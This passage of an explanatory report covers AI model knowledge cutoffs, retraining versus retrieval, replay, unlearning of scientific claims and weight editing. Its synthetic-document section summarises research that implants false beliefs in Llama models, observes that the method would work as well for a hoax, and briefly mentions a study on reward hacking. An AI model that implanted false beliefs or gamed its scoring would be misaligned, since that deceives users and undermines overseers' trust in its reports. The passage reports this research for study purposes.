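Developers' own pages give most of the dates needed to apply the formula. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on 9 June 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on 1 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives a June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The cutoff for its successor, 18 May, comes from a software directory entry, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* tracks release and cutoff dates for 20 models from eight developers.

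The gaps below run from the end of the month where the developer names only a month.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 6.3 |
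| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6.0 |

The two worked examples are therefore realistic. Between 9 June and 5 December 2026, the newest Fable model's knowledge was 4.6 months old on average. From 9 July, the knowledge of the newest OpenAI model in the table was 5.6 months old on average.

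A new model can be further behind when it comes out than its predecessor was on its release day. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. Someone who switched on the first day went from knowledge that was 6.6 months old to knowledge that was 6.0 months old.

Google's largest models went longest without newer text. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept that cutoff. By the time Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, the cutoff of its best Pro model was over 20 months old. Google's release notes for Gemini 4 Argon don't state its cutoff, so a maintainer should check the model's card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists under its release date.

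Jozefiak found published cutoffs for 10 of the 20 models in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives an eleventh, which the tracker omits. The tracker has no cutoff for any model from Mistral AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta published one for Llama 4, but the tracker has none for its two newer Muse models. Jozefiak points out that a blank doesn't prove that a developer never published a date. A maintainer who uses a model without a known cutoff has to estimate it from dated questions.

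### Users who stay on an old model

The formula covers only people who switch. For everyone else, the model's knowledge keeps ageing until the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its knowledge will be 16 months old. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date that Amazon's cloud service will stop offering that model, also about 16 months after its knowledge cutoff.

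Businesses often have good reasons to stay on an older model. Anthropic lists three changes in Fable 5.1 that break programs written for Fable 5, and an operator who has tested one model thoroughly may not want to repeat the work for another. How often the developer releases new models makes no difference to the users of these businesses, whose answers stay current mainly through retrieval.

On 8 October 2026, less than two months after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google started sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash without waiting for users to switch. Such redirects limit how old a model can get, but an operator's audit may then describe a model that users no longer reach. This redirect brought no newer knowledge, because both models have the same cutoff.

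### New releases with old knowledge

Many releases don't include newer text. Anthropic's pages list only five cutoffs for 13 recent Claude models. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 stop in January 2026. Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the three models numbered 5.5 stop in June 2026. A maintainer who used the time between releases in the formula, instead of the time between new cutoffs, would get an age that is much too low.

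One reason is that a developer can reuse a base model, the network after it has learned to predict text, and change only the later tuning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for its training data. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* already gave the March 2026 cutoff that both later versions have.

Two models can have the same training cutoff without sharing a base model. Haiku 5.5 costs a small fraction of what Fable 5.2 does, so it is presumably a much smaller network. Anthropic probably trained the two separately on text it had collected up to the same month.

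A single model's knowledge can also be more current in some subjects than in others. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash has information up to March 2026 in some domains, but in others its knowledge may stop in January 2025, the general cutoff for the Gemini 3 family. On release day, its knowledge was 5 months old in some subjects and possibly 19 months old in others, and the model card doesn't list which subjects got the newer text. This would happen if the company had trained an older base model further on selected material. Something similar might explain why Shankar found that Opus 5 seemed to know less than its stated cutoff implies.

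Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. The "reliable" knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. The dates are the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but not for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Haiku 4.5's training data cutoff as July 2025 and its reliable cutoff as February 2025. Haiku 4.5 came out on 15 October 2025, so the gap between cutoff and release was 2.5 or 7.5 months, depending on which cutoff is used.

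The reliable date is better for judging a range of positions, because a few documents from the last months of training data are unlikely to change a model's view of a field. One developer's reliable date is not comparable with another's training data date. Neither date replaces a test of the model's effective cutoff in the field.

### Which kinds of training can change a view of a whole field

Full pretraining, which starts from random weights, is the most thorough and most expensive way to change a model's views. The developer can choose the whole mixture of training text afresh, so an old position doesn't have to keep the advantage that years of repetition gave it.

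Continued pretraining trains an existing base model on newer text with the same training objective. This can shift the model's view of a field, because thousands of new papers together reflect the field's current assumptions, vocabulary and open questions. The size of the shift depends on the amount of new text and how late in training it comes. In OLMo 2, a smaller second stage of training was enough to change the date the model implicitly treats as the present.

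Later tuning uses far fewer examples. It can teach a model to list several positions or to put the newest one first, and it can teach individual revisions, as Wu and colleagues did for clinical recommendations. But somebody has to choose an example for every claim that should change. Claims nobody thought of stay as they were, so tuning is a poor way to update a model on a whole field.

### Forgetting and replay

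Continued pretraining can damage what a model learned earlier, because the model uses the same weights for old and new knowledge and the training adjusts them only to predict new text better. Researchers call this forgetting. It can accidentally narrow the model's range of positions, because researchers in a field may still hold positions that recent papers take for granted and no longer discuss. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing some of the older text into each update.

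Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested both on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between May 2013 and July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights first learned from 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the oldest snapshot. It then received the other 113 snapshots one at a time, with about 2.9 billion tokens of training for each. With replay, a share α of those tokens came from the newest snapshot, number t, and each earlier one supplied an equal part of the rest:

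(1 − α)/(t − 1)

For comparison, the researchers also trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on all the text available at the time. They scored every model on web pages kept out of training, using log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The table shows how each score differs from that of a model trained from scratch on text up to July 2024, and lower is better.

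| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the newest month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Replay with α = 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay with α = 1/2 and gradually smaller adjustments | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Replay with α = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| New model from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the model was best at predicting the newest text but forgot the most. Its log-perplexity on older text was 0.082 higher, which means its perplexity was 8.5% higher. With α = 1/t, every month counts equally, so by the last update the newest month made up less than 1% of the tokens and the model learned little from it.

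One model was trained continually, with half the tokens in each round drawn from the newest month and smaller adjustments to the weights in each successive round. It nearly matched seven models trained from scratch when tested on older text. It beat them on the newest text, mainly because they were up to two years old when tested. The continually trained model used 440 billion tokens in total, while the other seven together used 1.16 trillion and 2.6 times as much computing.

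The saving would be larger for a developer who wanted new models more often. By the same accounting, training a new model from scratch every month would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continued run.

### Fast and slow subjects

The benefit of replay depends on the subject. The next table gives the same kind of score for four subjects, on material from about the date of each model's newest text. PyTorch and NumPy are software libraries. The Stack Overflow and mathematics scores measure how well a model predicts accepted answers on question-and-answer sites.

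| Subject | No replay | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

Replay made predictions worse for PyTorch because much of the replayed text predates the library's first release in 2016. It improved predictions for NumPy, which dates from 1995. Without replay, the models got better at NumPy until about 2016 and then got worse. For mathematics, the most useful snapshots were from before February 2016.

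Using one value of α for everything is therefore a compromise. A model for research assistance might need a lot of old text in mathematics and much less in machine learning. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the replay share during training, but they didn't test this.

These results are only indirect evidence about a range of positions. A model can get better at predicting new papers and still give the old answer when asked a question. The researchers also tried to measure accuracy, but at this scale the results were mostly noise. The models were also far smaller than the assistants of 2026. The version with 1 billion weights forgot more than the one with 3 billion, so larger models may need less replay.

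In the benchmark, a model's ability to predict Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay. This fits Shankar's point that people keep writing about events long afterwards, and it means that a model trained just after the prevailing view in a field changes may learn the new view only weakly.

### How often is often enough

Cheaper updates justify more frequent ones. Suppose each refresh costs C, and each month of average age does harm worth h per month. The total cost per month is

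C/T + h(g + T/2)

which is lowest when T = √(2C/h). If continued pretraining makes a refresh four times cheaper, the best interval is half as long. The real saving is smaller than the computing figures suggest, because every release also needs tuning and safety testing, and these cost about the same however the developer trained the base model.

The value of h depends on how fast the field moves. Shojania and colleagues (2007) found that only 4% of medical reviews showed a sign of needing an update within a year of their last search. If a model's knowledge went out of date at that rate, about 2.5% of it would be outdated at an average age of 7.5 months and 1.5% at 4.5 months. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation for 15% of the medical guidelines in TempoMed-Bench, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because that test covers only recommendations that changed. Many of the changes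 were years old, however, so retraining more often would not by itself fix the errors. In medicine, choosing better training text probably matters more than adding an extra release each year.

In 2026, many famous problems in mathematics were resolved within months. When a field moves that quickly, a model whose knowledge is six months old will describe many solved problems as open.

### How much weight to give recent papers

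A developer can count some documents more than once in training. If repetition of old papers keeps an old view in place, counting recent papers several times should offset it. Let o be the number of old papers on a question, r the number of recent ones, b the number of recent ones that support a new position B, and w the weight of a recent paper. If no old papers support B, its share of the training text is

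wb/(wr + o)

In a hypothetical example, 900 older papers support position A. Of last year's 100 papers, 60 report independent experiments that support B, 20 support A, and 20 discuss a single preprint that proposes C.

| Training mixture | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper counts once | 92.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Recent papers count ten times | 57.9% | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| The same, but with one paper on C instead of 20 | 64.3% | 35.1% | 0.6% |

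Tenfold weighting raises B from a fringe view to a serious rival, as the 60 experiments warrant. But it does the same for C, which has the support of one preprint and a lot of commentary. If the authors withdraw the preprint, the model keeps what it learned from all 20 papers until the developer retrains it.

Recency weighting therefore amplifies fashions along with real changes. It also raises the share of text that researchers wrote with AI assistance, which could strengthen the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Keeping one or two papers per source of evidence, as in the last row, reduces both problems. Models follow frequencies only approximately, so the percentages can't be used to forecast the model's answers, and the developer still has to test those answers against a reference range.

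Developers routinely delete pages that are nearly identical to others, to avoid training on the same text many times. Li and colleagues did this within each month but not across months, partly because a page may change in only a few key facts. An updated Cochrane review can differ this little from the previous version. A filter that keeps the first copy it processes would delete the update, so the filter should keep the newest copy.

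Replay has a similar problem because it reteaches old claims along with knowledge worth keeping. Li and colleagues propose filtering the replayed text to keep its most useful parts, and adding dates to training documents. If a 2014 review carried its date, the model could learn what reviewers concluded that year without taking it as the current view. They list this as an idea for future work, so its effect on answers to open questions is uncertain.

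### Retraining or retrieval

| | Retraining | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to g + T months | Minutes after somebody adds the document |
| Cost | Very high for each refresh, but nothing extra per question | Low at the start, then a small amount per question |
| Depth | Can affect every answer, including the model's assumptions and search queries | Affects only answers for which the model finds and uses the document |
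| Reversal | Return to the earlier model and lose its other improvements, or train again | Delete or relabel the document |

TrustList gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens. Retrieving 10,000 tokens of documents for a question therefore adds 8 cents, or $8,000 for 100,000 questions. If many questions use the same documents, the operator can cache them and reuse them for a twentieth of that price, plus a storage charge. Pretraining a large model costs vastly more, but the developer can spread the expense over all its users.

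Many maintainers can't retrain their model. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, let alone continued pretraining, so an operator can only change the documents and instructions it receives or switch to another model. Effective cutoffs in the relevant field are a better basis for choosing a replacement than release dates.

Retrieval is the better choice for a change that is recent, concerns a few documents or might not last. Even Anthropic, which can retrain its models, uses supplied text for isolated facts. Willison (2026) reproduces standing instructions for Claude that include a notice that the company suspended two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls. According to the notice, Claude has no other source for this because the suspension happened after the training cutoff.

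Retraining is worth the wait when a change affects how a whole field thinks. Suppose a cosmologist asks an assistant to write code that analyses a galaxy survey. The assistant may not search for anything, because the request isn't about dark energy, and if its view is old it might build a constant dark energy density into the code. Adding reviews to the collection won't help if the assistant never searches for them, but training it on a few years of papers that treat whether the density is constant as an open question might help.

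The two also work well in sequence. The maintainer adds documents as soon as the field changes and keeps them until a model with a suitable cutoff comes out. Before removing any, they should ask the new model the dated questions again with search turned off. Phan and Nguyen found that a model can learn about a change and still default to the old answer, so a later cutoff alone doesn't justify removing the documents.

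## Retiring positions that evidence has overturned

Newer documents and newer training text teach a model the current view, but they rarely remove the old one. Once a position has fallen below the exit threshold, the maintainer has to decide what should happen to the model's knowledge of it. People tend to call every option "forgetting", although the options lead to different answers:

| Aim | Reply to "What should I do?" | Reply to "What was the old view?" |
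|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending the position | The current view | Unpredictable |
| Mark it as superseded | The current view, with a note of the change where it matters | The old view, its evidence and the reason researchers dropped it |
| Erase the knowledge | The current view, if the model has learned it | Nothing, or an invention |

A large replication failed to support ego depletion, a theory about self-control. A psychologist reading an older paper based on the theory needs an assistant that can explain it and mention the failed replication. An assistant that has merely stopped recommending the theory might do this, or it might avoid the subject. If the assistant has lost its knowledge of the theory, it can't explain the paper or warn someone who is about to propose the same theory under a new name.

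For research use, marking an overturned position as superseded is better than erasing it. Settled questions sometimes reopen, as many Cochrane verdicts have, and an assistant can describe such a reversal properly only if it retains both positions. Erasure makes more sense for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to make a toxin. Even for the invented disease bixonimania, a model that can identify the hoax is more useful than one that does not recognize the name.

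*ScienceMeter* (2025) distinguishes two ways an update can damage a model's old knowledge. A claim is distorted if the model used to get it right and now confidently gets it wrong, and lost if the model is no longer confident. *ScienceMeter* treats distortion as worse. In computer science, the best of five update methods kept 85.9% of the old claims, so about one in seven was distorted or lost even though the update was supposed to leave them alone. The best result for new claims was 71.7%.

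### Removing a claim or only its wording

Unlearning is the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested it with a benchmark called SciUnlearn. They took papers from Dolma, a public collection of text used to train the OLMo models, so OLMo had probably been trained on the claims. The benchmark covers 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, 127 claims from 78 medical papers, and 141 claims from 91 retracted papers.

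Only the retracted papers contain withdrawn claims. A typical computer science claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking job skills in English but worse in other languages. This claim doesn't need to be retired, but it can be used to test whether a claim can be removed.

GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains a stated fact. After filtering out unsuitable questions, Paul and colleagues split the rest into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. They trained a model to stop giving the right answers to one set and tested it on both. Accuracy should fall on both sets if the training removes a claim, but mainly on the set used for training if it removes only a wording.

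One of the methods, gradient difference, changes the model's weights θ at each step to

θ′ = θ − ηw_r∇L_retain + ηw_f∇L_forget

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The update lowers the loss on questions the model should still answer and raises it on questions it should forget. η is the step size, and w_r and w_f balance the two goals. Another method, negative preference optimisation, makes the target answers less probable than they were in the original model. Paul and colleagues also ran a version that adds training on the questions to retain.

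The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after removal. The first question set was used for training. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Claims, model and method | Questions used for removal | Same claims, other wording | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, OLMo 3, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
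| Computer science, Llama 3, gradient difference | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 | 64.7 → 63.0 |
| Medicine, OLMo 3, gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
| Retracted papers, OLMo 3, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Medicine, Llama 3, negative preference with retained questions | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Retracted papers, Llama 3, negative preference with retained questions | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

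In the first row, accuracy fell by 36 points on the questions used for removal and by one point on the others. The model still had the claims and had learned to answer particular questions about them wrongly. This is clearest on the true-or-false questions, where the model got 68 of 101 wrong in the set used for removal and none of 101 wrong in the other set. If it had lost the claims, it would have gotten about half of each set right by chance.

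Paul and colleagues count wrong answers as successful forgetting, but many of these answers are what *ScienceMeter* calls distortions. A model that replies "false" to a true statement is asserting its opposite. This would be a poor way to retire even a retracted finding, because a retraction doesn't always mean the finding is false.

The two Llama runs at the bottom of the table did reduce accuracy on both sets, but general knowledge scores also fell by 14 to 17 points. When Paul and colleagues swapped the roles of the question sets, accuracy again fell on both, and general knowledge scores dropped to 43.2 in the medical run and 56.4 in the run on retracted papers. Accuracy rose on the medical questions the model was meant to retain, but this is weak evidence of precision because the method trains the model on retained questions. These runs may have removed the claims, or they may have damaged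 the model in a way that lowers its accuracy on any question outside that training.

In the swapped run on retracted papers, accuracy on the set used for removal ended at 1.8%. Guessing would score far higher, because many of the questions offer only two answers. Either the model had learned to pick wrong answers or it no longer produced answers in a usable form.

Unlearning also seems to work worst on widely cited claims, which would include the once-dominant views a maintainer would most want to retire. The papers whose claims it degraded in both question sets tended to have fewer citations than those whose claims it degraded in only one. Paul and colleagues suggest that a widely cited claim also appears in some form in many other papers, so a model can still recall it after losing one wording. All the tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

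### Training on documents that state the new view

Instead of taking a belief away, a developer can train the model on text that assumes a different one. Researchers call this synthetic document finetuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply models hold beliefs acquired this way. They worked with false claims, so that any sign of belief had to come from the training, and used the following steps:

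1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model invent types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and papers, and then write about 40,000 of them.
3. Have the model criticise and revise each document.
4. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all of this text.

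Generating about 20 million tokens of documents for one claim cost roughly $80. Belief usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. To test whether the model used a claim as well as repeating it, the researchers gave it related tasks. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers then challenged the belief by telling the model its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

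Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a model treats a statement as true from its internal activity. A stricter version looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge.

| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Looks true to the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive instructions in the prompt | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually, but not to the stricter probe |
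| Direct editing of weights (AlphaEdit) | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually, unless the claim is absurd | Usually, unless the claim is absurd | Usually, and the most plausible claims also pass the stricter probe |

Training on documents therefore changed far more than a stock answer. Greater variety among the documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect ones. In SciUnlearn, by contrast, training on a few fixed questions changed little beyond the answers to those questions.

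A real scientific revision should be easier to implant than most of these claims, because it is plausible and supported by evidence. But some qualities that Slocum and colleagues count as success could cause trouble in research. Their trained models often argued back when challenged and tried to persuade the opponent. An assistant that defends the new view this firmly might also resist evidence from a later trial that supports the old one. The training also worked almost equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. It would presumably work just as well for a hoax, so the maintainer has to judge the evidence before writing any documents.

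The method can also make a model bring up the claim where it isn't relevant. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training text and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

There may be less visible damage too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral. The models' scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, so a maintainer who checked only those would have missed this decline.

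Sutradhar and Roger tested an alternative in which adding a fact would take only a new line in a labelled slot in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that slot. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the model's rate of belief rose from 0.09 to 0.86 with 10,000 training facts. It kept more of its ability to tell what is real, but backed down more easily when a user objected.

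A maintainer might like this approach because deleting one line would undo a revision. However, the measure counts an answer as belief only if the model uses the fact without mentioning where it came from. A research assistant should instead name the source of a revised view. Sutradhar and Roger see the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for deployed models.

A model may also fail to act on an implanted belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good conduct. The training was meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but it did not. Similarly, a model might describe a new standard of evidence correctly and still design experiments by the old one.

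To retire a position, a maintainer would want documents that describe the old view, the evidence for it, what overturned it and how certain the new view is. None of these studies tested such documents. Sutradhar and Roger edited their documents to remove hedges and every allusion to the true fact, so the model was left with a view without its history.

### Editing weights and keeping the old answer

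Direct editing treats part of the network as a lookup table. The editor finds the layers where the model seems to store a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" and changes their weights so that the same subject leads to a new answer. This takes seconds per fact and suits facts of this form.

To use AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to break each claim into short sentences, a form that scientific positions rarely fit. The model couldn't connect a sentence with the others if it left out the context, but including the context tied the edit to the extra words. A position such as "this drug helps high-risk patients, with low certainty" would have the same problem.

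Ordinary editing also overwrites the old answer, which then disappears from questions about the past. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found a likely reason. In the layers that editors usually change, the model's representation of a subject is almost the same whatever date the question mentions, and the date takes effect later in the network. An edit at that point can't store separate answers for separate dates. PRISM Edit instead searches for a single change that works for all of them, by minimising

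L_new + 2L_old + 2L_undated + Ω

L_new is the loss for the new answer to a question with a recent date, and L_old is the loss for the old answer to a question with an earlier date. L_undated is the loss for the new answer when the question has no date, and Ω discourages side effects. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 real changes, such as a person's move to a new employer, with Llama 3 8B:

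| Method | New answer, recent date | Old answer, earlier date | New answer, no date | Right for both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit comes closest to marking a fact as superseded, but it got at least one of the two dates wrong in almost two thirds of cases. In a smaller test, the model gave the new answer to at least 69% of undated questions with the undated term, and to at most 45% without it. Many models had the same weakness with Vietnam's provinces.

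Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, penalise the old answer directly. Their method, Synapse, first trains a model on synthetic news articles about fictional events of the 2030s. It then applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of answers, where the worse answer may be outdated, invented or an unnecessary refusal. Models trained with Synapse were about 14 percentage points more accurate on questions about the new events than models trained with earlier methods.

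Penalising the old answer everywhere could stop a model from explaining it. A developer could avoid this by using training pairs in which the preferred answer depends on the period the question asks about. The preferred answer would be the new view for "What do researchers think now?" and the old one for "What did most researchers think in 2010?" This hasn't been tried on scientific positions, so for now the most dependable way to mark a position as superseded is to say so in the documents the assistant reads.

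### Age is a reason to check, not to remove

Age is a poor guide to whether a result is right. Some maintainers may still want to give every position an expiry date, because a program can enforce it without judgment. With a five-year limit, the 1950 studies in Britain and the United States that linked smoking to lung cancer would have been discarded in 1955, though their finding still stands. The same limit would have kept faulty proofs until 2031 from the three mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after one day in October 2026.

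Counting from the latest confirmation instead doesn't help much. Scientists stop testing what they regard as settled, so the best-established results would be among the first to expire.

A claim's age counts as evidence against it when the claim describes the world at a particular time. "This antibiotic cures the infection" becomes less reliable as bacteria evolve resistance, and "language models can't do this task" may be out of date within months. The original measurement may have been correct, so the maintainer should specify the period in which the claim holds.

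For everything else, evidence should trigger the change. Each entry in the reference range lists the studies it rests on, so a program can check for retractions, corrections, replications and new versions of those studies. When it finds one, the maintainer recalculates the weights. However, somebody still has to notice the new evidence, which may use different terms or appear in a journal nobody is monitoring.

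Review dates guard against this. If positions in a field change at a rate r per year, the chance that one has changed after t years is 1 − e^(−rt). To keep that chance below q, the maintainer should look again after

t = −ln(1 − q)/r

Shojania and colleagues found a sign of change in 11% of medical reviews within two years of the last search, or about 0.058 per review per year. If q, the accepted chance of a sign of change before the next check, is 10%, that check is due after 1.8 years. In a field where the rate is 2.7 times as high, it is due after eight months.

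A review date should prompt a search, but its passing isn't a reason to remove a position. If the search finds nothing new, the maintainer sets another date. If nobody has time to search, the position stays, and the assistant can mention when somebody last checked it. Automatic removal would drop positions just because nobody had time to check them. Most Cochrane reviews have never been updated, so this rule would have removed all their conclusions without anyone finding fault with them.

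### A record of each change

A maintainer who retires a position should write down what changed and why. Position A from the earlier invented example would have this record after a third, independent study:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | A |
| Old status | Reasonable minority position, probability 0.10 |
| New status | Superseded: off the short list for ordinary answers, still on the longer list for research |
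| Evidence | Studies one, two and three, with the likelihoods used for each and a note that they share no data |
| Date | The day study three appeared, and the day the maintainer made the change |
| What would reverse it | Retraction of study two or three, or a new independent result at least 4.5 times as probable under A as under the other positions |

The 4.5 comes from the entry threshold. A's probability is now about 0.012, which means odds of 0.0117. To re-enter at a probability of 0.05, it needs odds of 0.0526, which is 4.5 times its current odds. If nobody can defend likelihoods for the question, the last field can describe the result in words, such as "a large blinded trial that finds an effect".

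Writing the reversal condition at the time of the change makes it harder to change the standard later, when the maintainer may have grown attached to the new view. It also helps with Yadav's problem of telling whether an old claim has new support or is only being repeated, because a new trial might meet the condition but a repost of an old paper doesn't.

Public databases already store part of such a record. Huang and colleagues took their test cases from Wikidata, where a statement can have start and end dates. Dates are enough to record who held an office, but a record of a scientific position also needs to include the grounds for it.

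The maintainer should add new records without overwriting earlier ones. Each record should quote the old position in full, because models recall earlier guidelines too poorly to reconstruct it. The collection the assistant searches should include a short version of the record, just as it should include a visible notice for retracted papers. For position A, the short version could read: "Many researchers favoured A until two independent studies pointed to B. A result that clearly favours A would reopen the question."

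The developer can also use the record to write questions that test whether the retirement worked. The assistant should give the current view when asked without a date, explain the old view when asked about the past, and name the evidence that separates them. If the developer has trained the model on the change, the test needs wordings that were not used in training, since SciUnlearn's models failed on one set of questions and passed on the other. The tester should also play a user who argues for the old position, once with no new evidence and once with a result that meets the reversal condition. The assistant should hold its position in the first conversation and reconsider it in the second.

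## Two revisions worked through: neurons in interpretability and a proof in complexity theory

Developments in late 2026 call for different revisions to the range of reasonable positions on two research questions. The range widens on whether single neurons in language models have understandable meanings, because researchers now have a serious new answer. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, two AI companies proved a conjecture from 1979, which leaves only one reasonable position on whether it is true.

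The newest Claude and GPT models have training cutoffs of June and May 2026, before either change. The descriptions below of how such a model would answer without search are reasoned predictions, not test results.

### The older view of neurons

A neuron in a language model is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to what it passes to later layers. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as a city or a verb tense, researchers could learn a lot about a model by listing what its neurons respond to.

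Early examples suggested that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit that seemed to spread a car detector across neurons for dogs. The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in 2022. On this view, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, because concepts that rarely occur together don't interfere much.

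*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Anthropic (2023), concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the activity of a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 "features", only a few of which are active at a time. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret, and gave the median neuron a score of 0 out of 14. Most later tools for looking inside language models used learned features of this sort.

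### New evidence for reading neurons directly

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given behaviour. Their work made neurons a practical alternative to autoencoder features, but it didn't show that most neurons have one meaning.

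Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, made that claim in October. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early examples. Nothing later in the image network used the supposed mixture of car and dog neurons, and flaws in the network's design caused the confusion in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained the network with modern improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

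Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are offshoots of one meaning. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

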